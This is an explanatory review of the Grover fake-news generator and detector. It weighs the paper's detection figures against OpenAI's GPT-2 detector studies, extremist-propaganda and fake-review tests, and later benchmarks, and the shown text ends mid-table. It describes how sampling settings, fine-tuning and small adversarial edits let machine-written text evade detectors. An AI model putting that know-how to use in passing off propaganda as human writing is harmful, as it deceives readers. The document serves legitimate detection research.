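# How Rowan Zellers's claims for the Grover fake-news detector held up

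## What Grover's authors measured and claimed

Grover is a language model that writes news articles. With some further training, it can also label articles as written by a person or a machine. Rowan Zellers, then a PhD student at the University of Washington, built it with colleagues there and at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and they presented it in May 2019. He later worked at OpenAI, and by 2026 he was a researcher at the AI company Thinking Machines.

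Three months before Grover appeared, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model fluent enough that the company at first withheld its larger versions. Zellers's group worried that people would use such models to deceive readers with "neural fake news", their term for machine-written propaganda in the style of real journalism. As far as they knew, people still wrote most online disinformation by hand. The group followed a practice from computer security, where researchers work out an attack to study defences against it. They built a model that could write fake news, then looked for the best way to detect its output.

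In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported that the best detector of Grover's fake news was Grover itself, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best existing detectors. They therefore argued that researchers should release strong generators, because defenders need them. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported a contrary result for GPT-2 text. How to interpret the Grover result depends largely on what the 92% and 73% figures compare.

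### How Grover writes an article

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text of N tokens is the product of these:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

A generator is a language model used to write text. It repeatedly picks a token according to the model's probabilities for the next one and adds it to the text. The rule for picking tokens is called the sampling method, and it strongly affects detection.

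Plain sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. This leaves in the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together likely enough that the generator sometimes picks one and the text degrades. Top-k sampling avoids the tail by drawing only from the k most likely tokens. Ari Holtzman, the second author of the Grover paper, and others proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). It draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that, unlike the top-k set, this set grows and shrinks with the spread of the probabilities. At p = 0.96, it might hold a single token after "Prime Minister Theresa" and thousands at the start of a new sentence.

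Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 but a new way of handling the parts of an article. The team treated each article as five fields (web domain, date, authors, headline and body). In training, they split the fields at random into two groups and had the model predict the tokens of one group, then the other. They also left out fields at random so that the model learned to work without them. A user can therefore supply a domain, date and headline, and have Grover write a body in the matching style, invent an author, and then rewrite the headline to fit. The team trained Grover on RealNews, a 120-gigabyte dataset they collected from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexed. They built three sizes: Grover-Base with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Grover-Large with 355 million, and Grover-Mega with 1.5 billion, the same as the largest GPT-2. Training Grover-Mega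 took two weeks and cost about $25,000 in computing.

To test how well Grover wrote propaganda, the team asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate articles from 1 to 3. Articles from known propaganda sites averaged 2.19 for overall trustworthiness, and Grover's rewrites of them averaged 2.42. Grover did not beat human journalists on ordinary news. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), suspected that the raters were responding to style. The workers had judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, and the rewritten propaganda may simply have picked up the tone of reputable news. That seems a fair reading, though a trustworthy tone is most of what a propagandist would gain from the rewrites.

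### Machine-written and false are different things

A detector is a model that labels a text as human-written or machine-written. The Grover paper calls it a discriminator or a verifier, and is a little inconsistent about what it does. In the early sections, the verifier sorts stories into real and fake. In the experiments, the labels are Human and Machine, and whether a story is true doesn't affect the scoring. A machine's accurate summary of a basketball game would count as Machine, and a vaccine scare that a person made up would count as Human.

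The NeurIPS meta-review of *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) objected mainly that the paper risked conflating "fake text" with "fake news". The 92% figure measures how well Grover distinguished machine-written from human-written text. The authors promised the reviewers clearer terms and reported a further experiment in which Grover told real news from human-written propaganda with 98% accuracy. But propaganda sites differ from newspapers in tone as well as truthfulness, and a model could reach that score on tone alone. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors in general "primarily leverage distributional features rather than evidence".

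### The test

The team took 10,000 news articles from April 2019, a month that Grover's training data did not cover, and had a generator write a new body for each one from the original's domain, date, authors and headline. Another 10,000 April articles served as the human-written examples. Of these 20,000 human and machine articles, the team used 10,000 to train the detector, 2,000 for validation (choosing settings) and 8,000 to test it, with each set split evenly between human and machine.

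The main score is unpaired accuracy, the share of articles the detector labels correctly when it receives them one at a time. Guessing would score 50%. The authors also ran an easier paired test, in which the detector receives a real article together with the machine's version of it and only has to give the machine's version the higher probability of being machine-written. In the 2019 paper, Grover-Mega scored 97.4% on its own articles in the paired test. The unpaired score matters more because website moderators don't get such pairs.

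Even that score makes a detector look better than it is if machine-written articles are rare. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and a 92% accurate detector errs equally often on both kinds. It flags 92 of the machine-written articles and 792 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so only about one flagged article in ten is machine-written.

To turn Grover into a detector, the team put a special token at the end of each article and fine-tuned the model to label the article from its internal state at that token. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific set of texts.) They did the same with GPT-2. They also took BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions instead of writing it from left to right, gave it some extra training on RealNews, and then fine-tuned it.

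The team started the Grover detector from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, taken at step 700,000 of the same training run that produced the generator at step 800,000. They wrote that this would "ensure minimal overlap" between the parameters of the two. The third NeurIPS reviewer could not see how, and it is hard to see how, since the detector started as an earlier copy of the generator with seven eighths of the same training. The authors replied that overlap is difficult to measure, and that Grover was still the best detector when the generator was a Grover model of another size, with no parameters in common. Their results support the second point. But the 92% figure comes from the case where both models came from the same run, and they did not test a detector that started from an independently trained model of the same size, which a defender facing someone else's generator would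 more likely have.

In another respect, the test was difficult. For every pairing of generator and detector, the team tried top-p values from 0.90 to 1.0 (plain sampling), found the value at which the detector did worst on the validation articles, and reported its test accuracy at that value, so the 92% does not come from an easy setting. But the detector had trained on examples that came, in the team's words, from "the exact adversary that we will encounter at test time".

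### 92% against 73%

These scores are for articles written by Grover-Mega, the generator whose articles were hardest to detect. Some numbers in the paper's final version, from December 2020, differ from those in the 2019 version.

| Detector | Parameters | Unpaired accuracy, final version | Unpaired accuracy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% | 80.8% |
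| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | about 340 million | 68.0% | 73.1% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 71.3% | 70.1% |

The 73% in the abstract is BERT-Large's score from 2019, which no longer matches the table. In the final version, BERT-Large gets 68.0% and the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 gets 70.1%. With 8,000 test articles, the sampling error on such a score is about half a percentage point, so chance in the selection of articles cannot explain a five-point drop. The old figure understates Grover's lead, which would now be 92% against 70%. The drop suggests that the baselines are sensitive to details of the set-up, and that differences of a few points between detectors deserve little weight.

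The larger problem with the comparison is that one detector has 1.5 billion parameters and the other has less than a quarter as many. At equal size, Grover-Large beats GPT-2 by 79.5% to 70.1%, a gap of about 9 points. Going from Grover-Large to Grover-Mega adds another 12 points. More than half of the headline advantage therefore appears only with the bigger model, which is also the only one in the table that shares a training run with the generator. Zellers and his coauthors had no 1.5-billion-parameter detector from another model family for comparison, and at first they could hardly have had one, because OpenAI did not release the GPT-2 of that size until November 2019.

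Zellers and colleagues reported in 2019 that detection accuracy depended on the relative sizes of the detector and the generator. When both were Grover models of the same size, accuracy was roughly 90% at each size. It rose above 98% when the detector was larger and fell below 81% when the generator was larger. Grover-Mega shares no parameters with the smaller Grovers, so a detector can evidently do very well without being nearly identical to the generator, provided it is larger.

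Something other than size contributes to the remaining 9 points, since Grover-Base does slightly better in the final table than the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, with about a third of the parameters. The authors suggest that detector and generator share an "inductive bias", meaning built-in tendencies in how a model processes text. But Grover was also trained on far more news than its rivals. GPT-2 was trained on web pages of all kinds, and BERT had only 50,000 steps of news training against Grover-Mega's 800,000. The second NeurIPS reviewer thought the result was less evidence about Grover than evidence that "it takes a thief to catch a thief", and expected a GPT-2 trained on RealNews to detect its own articles better than Grover could. The reviewer wanted several generators, each tested as a detector on the output of all the others. The authors answered that BERT had done worse even after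 training on RealNews with the article fields included, which is relevant but does not settle the GPT-2 comparison.

### Why Grover catches Grover

The authors' explanation starts with a mismatch called exposure bias. A language model is trained to predict the next token of text that people wrote, but when it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, including any errors. It wasn't trained on such text, so one odd token makes another more likely.

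They looked for this drift with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Articles that Grover-Mega generated by plain sampling had higher perplexity under the model than human articles did, and the gap widened later in the article as the generated text drifted further from human news. Sampling with p = 0.96 lowered the perplexity and limited its growth.

Top-p sampling leaves a different trace, however. People use unlikely words now and then, but a top-p generator never picks a token from outside its set. If each human token independently had a 96% chance of falling in the top-p set, the chance that all n tokens of a passage did so would be 0.96ⁿ. That is about 1.7% for a passage of 100 tokens, and less than one in a billion billion for an article of 1,024 tokens, the longest in the test. In a top-p generator's text, every token falls in the set. A detector can therefore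 recognize machine text by the absence of the four or so surprising tokens that a person would have used in every hundred.

The calculation is idealised, because human tokens are not independent and the top-p set often holds more than 96% of the probability, since a single near-certain token can fill it alone. It still gets the direction of the effect right. The person running the generator has to cut some of the tail to keep the text from drifting, but cutting a lot makes the missing tail conspicuous. Detection was hardest at intermediate values of p, from roughly 0.92 to 0.98 depending on the detector.

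To notice that the tail is missing, a detector needs some idea of where it should begin, which depends on the generator's own probabilities. A detector with similar probabilities can place the cut-off in nearly the same spot, but one that models language differently will place it elsewhere and find tokens on both sides. The authors suggest that this is why Grover does well and BERT does not. In support, they point out that the p that was hardest for BERT-Large was considerably lower than the p that was hardest for Grover-Large, as though BERT-Large gained little from the larger cut that a lower p makes.

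This explanation is plausible, and the perplexity curves support its first half fairly well, but the second half is more of a conjecture. Zellers and his coauthors write only that Grover "might be" the best at catching Grover for this reason. The reviewer who had asked about overlap complained that the section did not really explain how the detector tells the two kinds of text apart once the generator trims its tail. A more direct test would have been to check whether the detector's verdicts depend on the number of tail tokens in an article, for instance by adding a few to machine-written text.

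### When the generator is not the one in training

A defender will rarely have 5,000 labelled articles from the generator an adversary is using. Zellers and colleagues studied this case in what they called a weak-supervision test. The adversary used Grover-Mega at p = 0.96, a value the defender did not know. The defender had only x articles from Grover-Mega and filled the remaining 5,000 − x places in the training set with articles from a smaller Grover, each generated at a random p between 0.9 and 1.0.

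A detector trained only on 16 to 256 Grover-Mega articles had an accuracy of around 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from Grover-Large raised accuracy to around 78%. As the share of Grover-Mega articles rose, accuracy climbed to 92%.

A smaller relative of the generator does help, then, and this is probably the paper's best evidence that access to generators is useful to defenders. But the target was only mildly unfamiliar, since the stand-in had the same design and training data, and its sampling range included the target's setting. The defender also seems to have had Grover-Mega's weights (its trained parameters), though few of its articles, because the curve ends at 92% and only the Grover-Mega detector reaches that figure against Grover-Mega in the main results.

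The broadest claim is that Grover can detect text from a generator whose output it did not train on, which is called zero-shot detection. When a reviewer asked how Grover would do on other models' text, the authors replied with a new result. After training only on its own articles and human-written ones, Grover detected news by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. The paper includes this result in a footnote, which specifies the largest GPT-2. Zellers repeated the figure in *Why We Released Grover*, a 2019 essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, where he described the setting as "completely zero-shot".

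The footnote has too little detail to support a strong conclusion. It doesn't give the number of articles, how they were sampled or how GPT-2 was made to write news. It is also unclear whether 96% is accuracy on a balanced set, like the 92%, or just the share of GPT-2 articles that Grover flagged. The difference matters because a detector that called everything machine-written would score 100% on the second measure.

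The figure is also hard to reconcile with the authors' explanation. If Grover detects its own articles because it can tell where Grover's cut-off falls, it should have more trouble with GPT-2, whose cut-off depends on GPT-2's probabilities. Yet the reported score is higher than the one for Grover-Mega's articles. The two models share an architecture and a vocabulary of tokens, which may help the skill transfer. GPT-2 may also have been worse at news. At the two smaller model sizes, its perplexity on April 2019 articles was more than 5 points higher than that of the matching Grover, and a generator that is weak at news may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the cut-off. If the similarity between the models did help Grover detect GPT-2's articles, it did not help in the other direction, since the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 scored only 70% on Grover-Mega's articles.

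On their project site, *Grover* (2019), the team generalised from this result, describing a model that "can easily spot" its own fake articles and those of other AIs. Further down the page, they warned that Grover is no panacea and that "its performance might degrade in practice".

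## What OpenAI and its partners found with GPT-2 text

The claim that Grover could easily spot other models' writing rested on one footnote about GPT-2. OpenAI spent much of 2019 studying how well detectors could recognise GPT-2's text. It released the model in stages, from the 124-million-parameter version in February to the 1.5-billion-parameter one in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes the detection work.

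OpenAI compared Grover's published results with those from its own experiments, which used other detectors. Outside groups tested Grover on GPT-2 text. One was an OpenAI partner, the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), and another was studying fake product reviews.

### Counting words

OpenAI's simplest detector used nothing but word frequencies. It counted the single words and pairs of adjacent words in a text, and gave less weight to those that turn up in many texts. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then converted the weighted counts x₁, x₂, … into a probability:

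p(machine) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training sets the constant b and the weights w so that words GPT-2 overuses raise the probability and words it underuses lower it. OpenAI researchers Clark, Radford and Wu published the scores in notes accompanying the code.

| GPT-2 parameters | Plain sampling | Top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
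| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Larger models were harder to detect, especially with plain sampling. Top-k sampling made detection easier at every size, partly because the generated text had too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, as Clark and his coauthors noticed. This is probably because a particular name often falls outside the 40 most likely next tokens, while "he" or "she" falls inside. Zellers's group thought Grover's articles were detectable because they lacked unlikely tokens. The shortage of names is a crude form of the same pattern, and a word counter could find it without any model of the generator's probabilities.

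The word counter's 93% on the largest GPT-2 can't be compared directly with Grover's 92%, because the two detectors were tested on different kinds of text. Zellers's group had looked for the top-p setting that was hardest for each detector, while the word counter's score came from text limited to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which leaves obvious traces. OpenAI expected top-p text to be harder to detect than top-k text. The word counter was also about 15% less accurate on shorter passages of 500 characters, roughly a long paragraph.

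### Using GPT-2's own probabilities

A second test was closer to having a generator detect its own text. OpenAI had GPT-2 compute a text's total log probability, the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and labelled the text by whether that total was above or below a threshold. OpenAI called this "zero-shot" because the pretrained model had no detection training. The Grover paper had used the term for a trained detector tested on a generator it had not trained on.

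The largest GPT-2 labelled top-k text with 83% to 85% accuracy, which was worse than a method based on counting words. Using a bigger model didn't help much either. Clark and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 detected the largest one's top-k text as well as the largest did, and that the largest was rather bad at detecting top-k text from the smallest. Larger Grover detectors had been clearly better than smaller ones, but all of those had been trained for detection.

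Plainly sampled text was less probable than human text, but top-k text was more probable, so a defender who doesn't know the sampling method can't tell which side of the threshold is suspicious. A single total also doesn't show whether individual unlikely tokens are missing, which is what matters in Zellers's explanation. Clark and his coauthors suggested sorting the tokens by probability instead, which would keep some of that information. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that a generator's probabilities are useful for detection.

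OpenAI also fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and tested both detectors on the model's top-k output without retraining them. The word counter's accuracy fell from 93% to 70%, though about half of the drop was because the reviews were shorter. The probability threshold's accuracy fell less, from 82% to 76%.

### Why OpenAI's result was "in part contrary"

OpenAI's strongest detector was built on RoBERTa, a Facebook model. Like BERT, RoBERTa is trained to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so it isn't designed to write text from left to right. OpenAI fine-tuned versions with 125 million and 355 million parameters to distinguish the largest GPT-2 model's output from WebText, the collection of web pages GPT-2 was trained on. They detected the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy was lower on shorter passages but passed 90% at around 100 tokens,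 or about 70 English words.

OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-2 as a detector and found that RoBERTa was consistently more accurate than a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, it called this "in part contrary to the findings of GROVER", which suggested that the best defence against a generator was the generator itself. Its explanation was that a model that only has to classify text can use the context on both sides of each word, whereas a generator can use only the context before it.

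This is a problem for Zellers's account. If a detector does well because its probabilities resemble the generator's, GPT-2 should have had the advantage on GPT-2 text. When the Grover team compared models of about 350 million parameters, a smaller version of the generator clearly beat BERT, but OpenAI got the opposite order.

The two experiments are still not directly comparable. Zellers tested detectors on news articles by Grover, while OpenAI tested them on general web text by GPT-2. Zellers's bidirectional detector was BERT, and OpenAI's was its successor RoBERTa, which came out two months after the Grover paper. It is quite possible that BERT was a weak example of a bidirectional model. OpenAI also compared detectors of equal capacity, so its GPT-2 detector can have had only about 355 million parameters, the size of the larger RoBERTa, while the GPT-2 generator had 1.5 billion. Grover's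 92% came from a detector as large as the generator. OpenAI gave no score for a GPT-2 detector as large as its generator, so it did not test the strongest version of the Grover claim.

The 95% and the 92% also aren't directly comparable. OpenAI drew its top-p values at random between 0.8 and 1.0, and many values in that range exclude a lot of unlikely words, which presumably makes the text easier to detect. The Grover figure is for the hardest setting. OpenAI did show that a detector from another model family, with under a quarter of the generator's parameters, can do very well if it has plenty of the generator's output to train on.

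OpenAI did not think 95% was good enough. In August 2019, it wrote that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on a variety of text, and it named the Grover developers' approach as a promising one. When it released the detector in November, OpenAI wrote that people would need to combine it with human judgment and metadata, such as which accounts share an internet address. If one article in a hundred were machine-written, as in the earlier example, only about one in six flags from a 95% accurate detector would be right, compared with about ten in eleven at 99.9% accuracy.

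### Changing the sampling method

The 95% figure also depended on training the detector on suitable text. OpenAI made twelve detectors by fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large separately on the output of each of the four GPT-2 sizes under each of three sampling methods. It then tested every detector on all twelve kinds of output. Each test used 5,000 passages from WebText and 5,000 from GPT-2, all 510 tokens long.

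The scores below are for detectors trained on text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and tested on text from the largest one.

| Training text | Tested on plain sampling | Tested on top-k | Tested on top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 96.7% | 66.2% | 75.6% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 50.5% | 99.0% | 76.2% |
| Top-p, p from 0.8 to 1.0 | 93.4% | 96.3% | 95.7% |

In the middle row, a detector that is almost perfect on top-k text does no better than guessing on plainly sampled text from the same generator. Even when trained on the largest GPT-2's output, the top-k detector scored between 50.0% and 50.5% on plainly sampled text from all four model sizes. Presumably it had learned to look for the missing tail of unlikely words, which plain sampling leaves in. The plain-sampling detector also does worse on top-k text, but its drop is smaller.

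The detector trained on top-p text from the largest GPT-2 did much better, scoring between 94.4% and 97.1% on all twelve kinds of output. OpenAI did not explain why top-p training transfers so well, but it is probably because p ranged from 0.8 to 1.0. Top-p is the same as plain sampling at 1.0 and excludes many unlikely tokens at 0.8, so the training set contained something like both of the other methods. OpenAI also found that mixing sampling methods in the training data helped the detector generalise. Its publicly released detectors were trained on a mixture of plainly sampled and top-p text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*.

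Model size also mattered, mainly when a detector was trained on text from a smaller model than the one it was tested on. A detector trained on top-p text from the smallest GPT-2 scored 99.3% on that model's top-p text but 79.3% on the largest model's. One trained on the largest scored 96.0% on the largest and 96.9% on the smallest. This fits the Grover team's finding that a smaller stand-in for the adversary's generator helps only up to a point. The last row of the table is more encouraging, since a detector trained on a stand-in with half the target's parameters did almost as well as one trained on the target itself.

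However, all twelve generators in this experiment were GPT-2 models trained on the same web pages, so the results cover only differences in sampling and size within one model family. Hugging Face's documentation for the larger detector, *RoBERTa Large OpenAI Detector*, likewise lists its intended use as detecting text from GPT-2 models.

### Grover and extremist text

CTEC wanted to know what would happen if extremists adapted a generator to their own material. Its researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four ideologies: white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism. They fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 on each collection. To produce each prompted output, they gave the model the opening words "The greatest danger facing the world today is", used the last sentence of each reply as the next prompt,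 and joined four replies together. They generated about 50 of these outputs per model, along with several dozen unprompted samples from each.

They tested detection with the Allen Institute's public web version of the Grover-Mega classifier. Grover had not been trained on these models' output, so this was zero-shot detection in the Grover paper's sense. In their October 2019 report, which OpenAI included as an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, they wrote that detection fell steeply from ordinary GPT-2 text to text from the fine-tuned models. Grover labelled only a small percentage of the fine-tuned models' text as machine-written, but it labelled human text correctly almost every time.

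CTEC concluded that real-time detection of such propaganda was unrealistic for now. It noted that Zellers's group had warned that Grover might do badly on unfamiliar generators, but had also said it would improve quickly after seeing some of a generator's output. CTEC did not retrain Grover on the extremist text to test the second claim.

It is hard to know how much of the fall fine-tuning itself caused. Grover was trained to classify news articles, but the fine-tuned models generated manifestos, so the subject and style had changed along with the generator. The models may also have repeated passages from their human-written sources, which a detector could hardly be expected to label as machine-written. These distinctions may not matter much to a defender, because an extremist group would change the generator, subject and style all at once.

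CTEC nevertheless saw a use for Grover. It argued that a detector that almost never flags human writing can miss most machine-written posts and still expose an account that publishes many of them. Suppose the detector flags 2% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags one human post in a thousand. An automated account with 1,000 posts would then collect about 20 flags, while a human account with as many posts would collect about one. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a very low false-alarm rate, because the two accounts would look the same if the detector also flagged 2% of human posts.

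CTEC described its sample as small, and a small test cannot establish how often Grover mistakes human text for machine text. Even a detector that labels 50 out of 50 human texts correctly could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. Someone would have to run Grover on thousands of human posts of the relevant kind before relying on its results when it flags only one or two posts in a hundred.

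### Grover and fake reviews

OpenAI also cited a result that looks much better for Grover. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), Adelani, Mai and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Amazon and Yelp reviews. They prompted it with a real review and kept the generated reviews with the same positive or negative sentiment. OpenAI reported that the study's highest detection accuracy was 97%, for Grover on the Amazon reviews.

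In a July 2019 test on 150 fake reviews, Grover caught 97% of the Amazon fakes and 87% of the Yelp ones. Unlike Grover's 92% accuracy, these rates cover only fakes, so they don't measure how many genuine reviews Grover would have flagged.

A later version of the paper filled this gap with a test on 80 real and 160 fake reviews from each site. Adelani and colleagues now reported the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of real reviews it wrongly flags equals the share of fake reviews it misses. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. They also tested the detector that OpenAI had released in the meantime.

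| Detector | Amazon | Yelp | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 43.6% | 36.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's detector | 20.9% | 25.8% | 23.5% |

Grover's accuracy on Amazon reviews was close to chance. The two results are compatible if Grover was labeling most reviews as machine-written, including real ones, since that would catch nearly all the fakes. OpenAI's detector made about half as many errors on Amazon reviews. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 80 real reviews, though the smaller gap on Yelp might be due to chance. Combining the two detectors gave an overall error rate of 23.4%, so Grover added almost nothing to OpenAI's detector.

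This comparison is the closest the 2019 work comes to testing Grover and RoBERTa directly on the same text. RoBERTa did better, but OpenAI's detector had been trained on GPT-2 output, and the test text also came from GPT-2, though from a smaller model fine-tuned on reviews. The advantage could come from that training as much as from RoBERTa's design.

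## How detectors fare on unfamiliar generators and sampling settings

The Grover paper claimed that a generator is the best detector of its own text and that such a detector also catches text from other generators. The 2019 studies settled neither claim. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University tested Grover on text from many generators in 2020 and 2021. Most later studies used other detectors, so they are only indirect evidence about Grover, but they cover much better generators and many more sampling settings.

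### Grover on other generators' news

Uchendu, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, collected 1,066 news articles, mostly about politics, from CNN, the Washington Post and the New York Times. They had eight generators, including Grover, each write articles from the headlines. They then ran the public Grover detector, trained on 5,000 examples, without retraining it.

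They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision P (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) with recall R (the share of texts deserving the label that get it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Half the test articles were human-written, so a detector that called everything machine-written would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. An F1 near 0.67 therefore shows little or no skill.

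| Generator | Description | Grover detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | The detector's own generator | 0.81 |
| PPLM | GPT-2 steered towards political vocabulary | 0.78 |
| CTRL | Salesforce model with 1.6 billion parameters | 0.78 |
| FAIR | Facebook model from a 2019 translation contest | 0.76 |
| XLNet | Model that uses context on both sides of a word | 0.75 |
| GPT | Predecessor of GPT-2 | 0.73 |
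| GPT-2 | Version with 774 million parameters | 0.70 |
| XLM | Model for several languages | 0.69 |

*A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (Liyanage, Buscaldi and Nazarenko, 2022) says Uchendu showed that Grover "cannot correctly detect" text from any model but itself. The scores don't support such a sharp contrast. Grover scored highest on its own articles, but only 0.04 higher than on text from PPLM and CTRL, a difference that could be due to chance with a test set of this size.

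The scores still weaken the claim that Grover can detect text from other generators. An F1 of 0.70 on a balanced test means an accuracy of at most 77%, whereas Zellers had reported 96% for Grover on news generated by GPT-2. The GPT-2 in this test was about half the size of the one in Zellers's footnote, which should, if anything, have made its text easier to detect.

In a test that pooled all eight generators, with equal numbers of human and machine articles, Uchendu and colleagues report a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.56 for Grover. When machine articles outnumbered human ones by eight to one, recall stayed the same and precision fell to 0.33. Precision would fall this way only if the figures are for the human label, which had become the rare one. The figures imply that Grover flagged about 87% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also 44% of the human ones.

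Grover caught most text from unfamiliar generators, but its false-alarm rate was too high for any news site to accept. On CTEC's extremist material, it had made the opposite error, labeling most machine text as human. Its threshold evidently doesn't carry over from one kind of writing to another. One possible reason for the false alarms in 2020 is that some of the human articles were about the coronavirus, a subject that didn't exist when Grover was trained.

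Several small neural networks trained on the new data scored above 0.99 on Grover's articles, while Grover scored 0.81. Grover had not been trained on this batch of articles, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether a generator is its own best detector. The near-perfect scores from such simple models may also reflect a quirk of the batch.

The group's larger follow-up benchmark, *TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021), used 10,000 human news articles and 19 generators, including all three sizes of Grover. They cut the test articles in half to make the task harder and used the 355-million-parameter Grover detector. Its F1 was between 0.49 and 0.59 on every generator, lower than if it had labelled every article machine-written. It did no better on Grover's articles (0.51 to 0.58) than on other generators' articles. BERT and RoBERTa detectors fine-tuned on each generator's output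 scored 0.94 to 0.99 on the three Grovers. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which was not trained on Grover text, scored higher than the Grover detector on Grover-Base articles (0.84 to 0.58) but lower on Grover-Mega articles.

Grover did this badly even on text from the generator it was trained on, so something in the set-up, such as the shortened articles, probably also hurt its performance. Neither benchmark retrained Grover on the new text. They show that the public Grover detector did poorly on unfamiliar text, but they don't test one fine-tuned on an adversary's recent output, which Zellers's group thought would be strongest. Grover was also fragile on familiar text. Gagiano et al. (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Grover for Machine-Generated News Detection*, found that tiny edits could make it misjudge up to 97% of targeted articles when attempts were unlimited.

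### Training on one generator and testing on another

Research on other detectors gave a more favourable picture of transfer. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a separate detector for each of 13 generators, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and tested it on the rest. They took 5,000 human texts each from news, film reviews and Wikipedia, and had every generator continue the first 20 tokens of each text, with top-p sampling at p = 0.96. Their detectors were fine-tuned versions of ELECTRA, another model that reads in both directions. For a detector trained on generator M and tested on generator N, they measured

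gap = (accuracy on N of the detector trained on N) − (accuracy on N of the detector trained on M)

A gap of zero means that training on M's text works as well as training on N's own.

Many gaps were small, particularly when a detector trained on a medium-sized model's text was tested on text from a larger model in the same family. On news, the detector trained on GPT-3 lost 3.6 points on GPT-4's text. The gap from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to the largest GPT-2 was −4.4 points, so the smaller model's text was the better training material. That fits OpenAI's 2019 finding that this size of GPT-2 was a good stand-in for the largest.

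No detector worked on every generator, however, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were the hardest to detect for detectors trained only on other models. A detector trained on text from all 13 generators averaged 88.0% on news. When Pu and colleagues left four of the largest models, including GPT-4, out of the training data, the average was 88.2%. When they left out both GPT-3 and GPT-4, accuracy on GPT-4's news text fell to 42.7%, worse than guessing. Training on GPT-3, a related model, helped the detector recognize GPT-4's text more than training on the eleven unrelated generators did.

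The claim that a generator detects its own text best got a more direct test from Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*. They used pretrained models with no detection training. Their method relies on the tendency of a model's own text to sit at a local peak of probability, so that small changes make it less probable. For a text x, they replaced a few words at a time to make k altered versions x̃₁, …, x̃ₖ, and computed

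d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) · Σ log p(x̃ᵢ)

A high detector score suggests machine text. The reported measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5.

Models usually detected their own text best, but not by much. OPT-6.7B, a Facebook model with 6.7 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.91 on its own output. Smaller OPT models reached 0.87 to 0.89 on the same text, and a 125-million-parameter model from another developer reached 0.86. Averaged over all 15 generators, the smallest OPT model's AUC came within 0.07 of that for self-detection. On text from ChatGPT, whose probabilities outsiders could not see, the smallest OPT model scored 0.81 and OPT-6.7B only 0.58.

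Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that large models give high scores only to text from models of their own size or larger, while small models give high scores to nearly all machine text. The Grover paper's opposite result on size came from fine-tuned detectors, so both results can be right. Models were slightly better at detecting their own text, but a defender could do nearly as well with a small, free, unrelated model.

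### A benchmark at a fixed false-alarm rate

By 2024, many detectors were advertised as at least 99% accurate. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran 12 existing detectors on text from 11 generators in eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, and counted the share of machine texts it caught. A detector that guessed at random would catch 5% of machine texts.

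| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B (not chat-tuned) | All 11 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 56.7% |
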